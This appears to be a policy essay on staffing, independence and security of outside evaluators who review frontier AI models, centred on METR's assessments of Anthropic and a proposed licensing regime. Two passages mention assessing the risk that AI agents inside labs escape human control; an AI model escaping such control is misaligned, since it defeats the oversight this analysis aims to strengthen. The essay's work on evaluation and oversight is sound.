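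METR had already been working inside Anthropic on a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

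Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

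Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But the company under review also decided what the public could see. An accredited reviewer could partly solve this problem by giving the government an unredacted report, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases. Officials could then make a well-informed decision, although the public would still have to trust them and the reviewer.

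METR used the same work to check another part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date the assessment covered. A reviewer working at that pace could correct a developer's later decisions, but a license applicant would have to wait far longer than the 30 days assumed earlier.

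### Finding enough evaluators

Demand for outside reviewers is about to rise. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit.

If each company gave six people the access that METR's team has at Anthropic, the auditors would need 36 suitable people. But a small team can cover little, as METR's work on research acceleration shows. That work took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours, which is slightly more than the six-person, 30-day review in the earlier estimate. They spent that time mostly on one question about one company. A full review would also have to cover hacking, biological weapons, safeguards and security.

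One evaluator can cover several companies if it goes into less depth. In a single pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape control.

Accredited private bodies would hire from the same small group of experts as CAISI. They can offer higher pay and hire faster, so some people who would never work for the government might join them. But they would also hire experts away from CAISI, which would not increase the total number of experts available to review models.

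Dividing reviewers among several bodies also makes queues worse. In the earlier estimate, an agency with six teams and 50 models a year had more than six reviews to do at once about an eighth of the time. If three private bodies with two teams each shared those models equally, at least one body would have more reviews than teams about 40% of the time. Developers could avoid some delays by switching to a body with a free team, but the new reviewers would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

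Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make claims precise enough to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to act more like scientists, gathering new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

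Without a standard, a government can't certify that a body applies one competently, which is a serious problem for accreditation. The problem applies equally to government testing, though, and assessment methods are more developed for some subjects than others. Officials could now accredit bodies to test safeguards against known attacks or inspect the security of model weights, and add other risks when better methods exist.

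### Independence from developers

An evaluator paid by developers has the same weakness as a regulator funded by a few companies' fees, and probably to a greater degree. If two of five frontier developers are its clients, losing one would cost it about half its income.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the research assessment. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting company that announced a business partnership with it in December 2025. Accenture may still do careful work, but a government accreditor would have to decide whether a business partner counts as independent.

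Outside reviewers face problems besides money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It works from a research center that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges believes that the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to step aside.

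METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It twice said publicly that Anthropic's reports did not justify their conclusions. But Gyges is right about authority. METR can criticize Anthropic only because Anthropic gives it access, and a developer that expected a worse result could choose another evaluator or none.

A licensing law could fix much of this. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the government could assign reviewers instead of letting developers choose them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. The law could also give reviewers a right of access that developers could not withdraw.

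Deeper access brings a security risk, because an evaluator with several clients holds secrets from all of them. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information but considers both incidents near-misses. Accreditation would therefore need to cover an evaluator's security as well as its technical skill, and checking that security would also require government experts.

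### The staff needed to supervise reviewers

Delegation would reduce the government's work but not eliminate it. Suppose accredited bodies review all 50 models a year and recommend decisions, while officials do the following work at 70% utilization.

| Government work | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| Checking all 50 reports (two people, ten days each) | 4 |
| Repeating ten of the reviews in full (six people, 30 days each) | 7 |
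| Inspecting five accredited bodies (four people, 30 days each) | 2 |
| Total | 13 |

The government would need 13 people for this work, instead of the 35 it would need to do every review itself. But the outside bodies would need at least 35 reviewers, so the whole system would use at least 48. The earlier estimate also included 63 people to design the tests. If the government kept that job, its total staff would fall only from 98 to 76.

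If the outside bodies made the decisions, the government would no longer need the four people who check every report. Cutting the seven who repeat reviews would be unwise, because officials would rely on those repeat reviews to discover that an evaluator had become careless. These seven are also the hardest to hire, since they need the same skills as the people whose work they check. Without them, the government could soon be in the FAA's position, with formal control over a process it no longer understood.

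### The case for government testing

With so few developers, Khan's argument that the government should do the testing itself is strong. CAISI would not depend on developers for income, unless Congress chose to fund it with fees, and no developer could switch to a more lenient tester. Its staff can work with classified information about cyberattacks and biological weapons that most private evaluators could not see. The government would also avoid spending a year or more writing accreditation rules for evaluators that would have perhaps five clients among them.

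The case for outside bodies would be stronger if the number of models needing review grew into the hundreds. Private bodies could expand faster than a federal agency, and each would depend less on any one client if it had more of them. They would be best suited to routine checks of updates and smaller models, much as the FDA's third-party review program covers lower-risk devices.

Government testers have their own problem with independence, since the administration could stop CAISI from publishing its assessments. METR published criticism of Anthropic during the same months. A developer can restrict what METR sees, but it could not stop METR from publishing about AI altogether.

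Congress could have CAISI do the reviews on which a license depends, and give an outside body a legal right of access to repeat a few of them each year and publish its conclusions. If the outside body repeated ten reviews a year, and each took six people 30 working days, about seven full-time reviewers would be enough.
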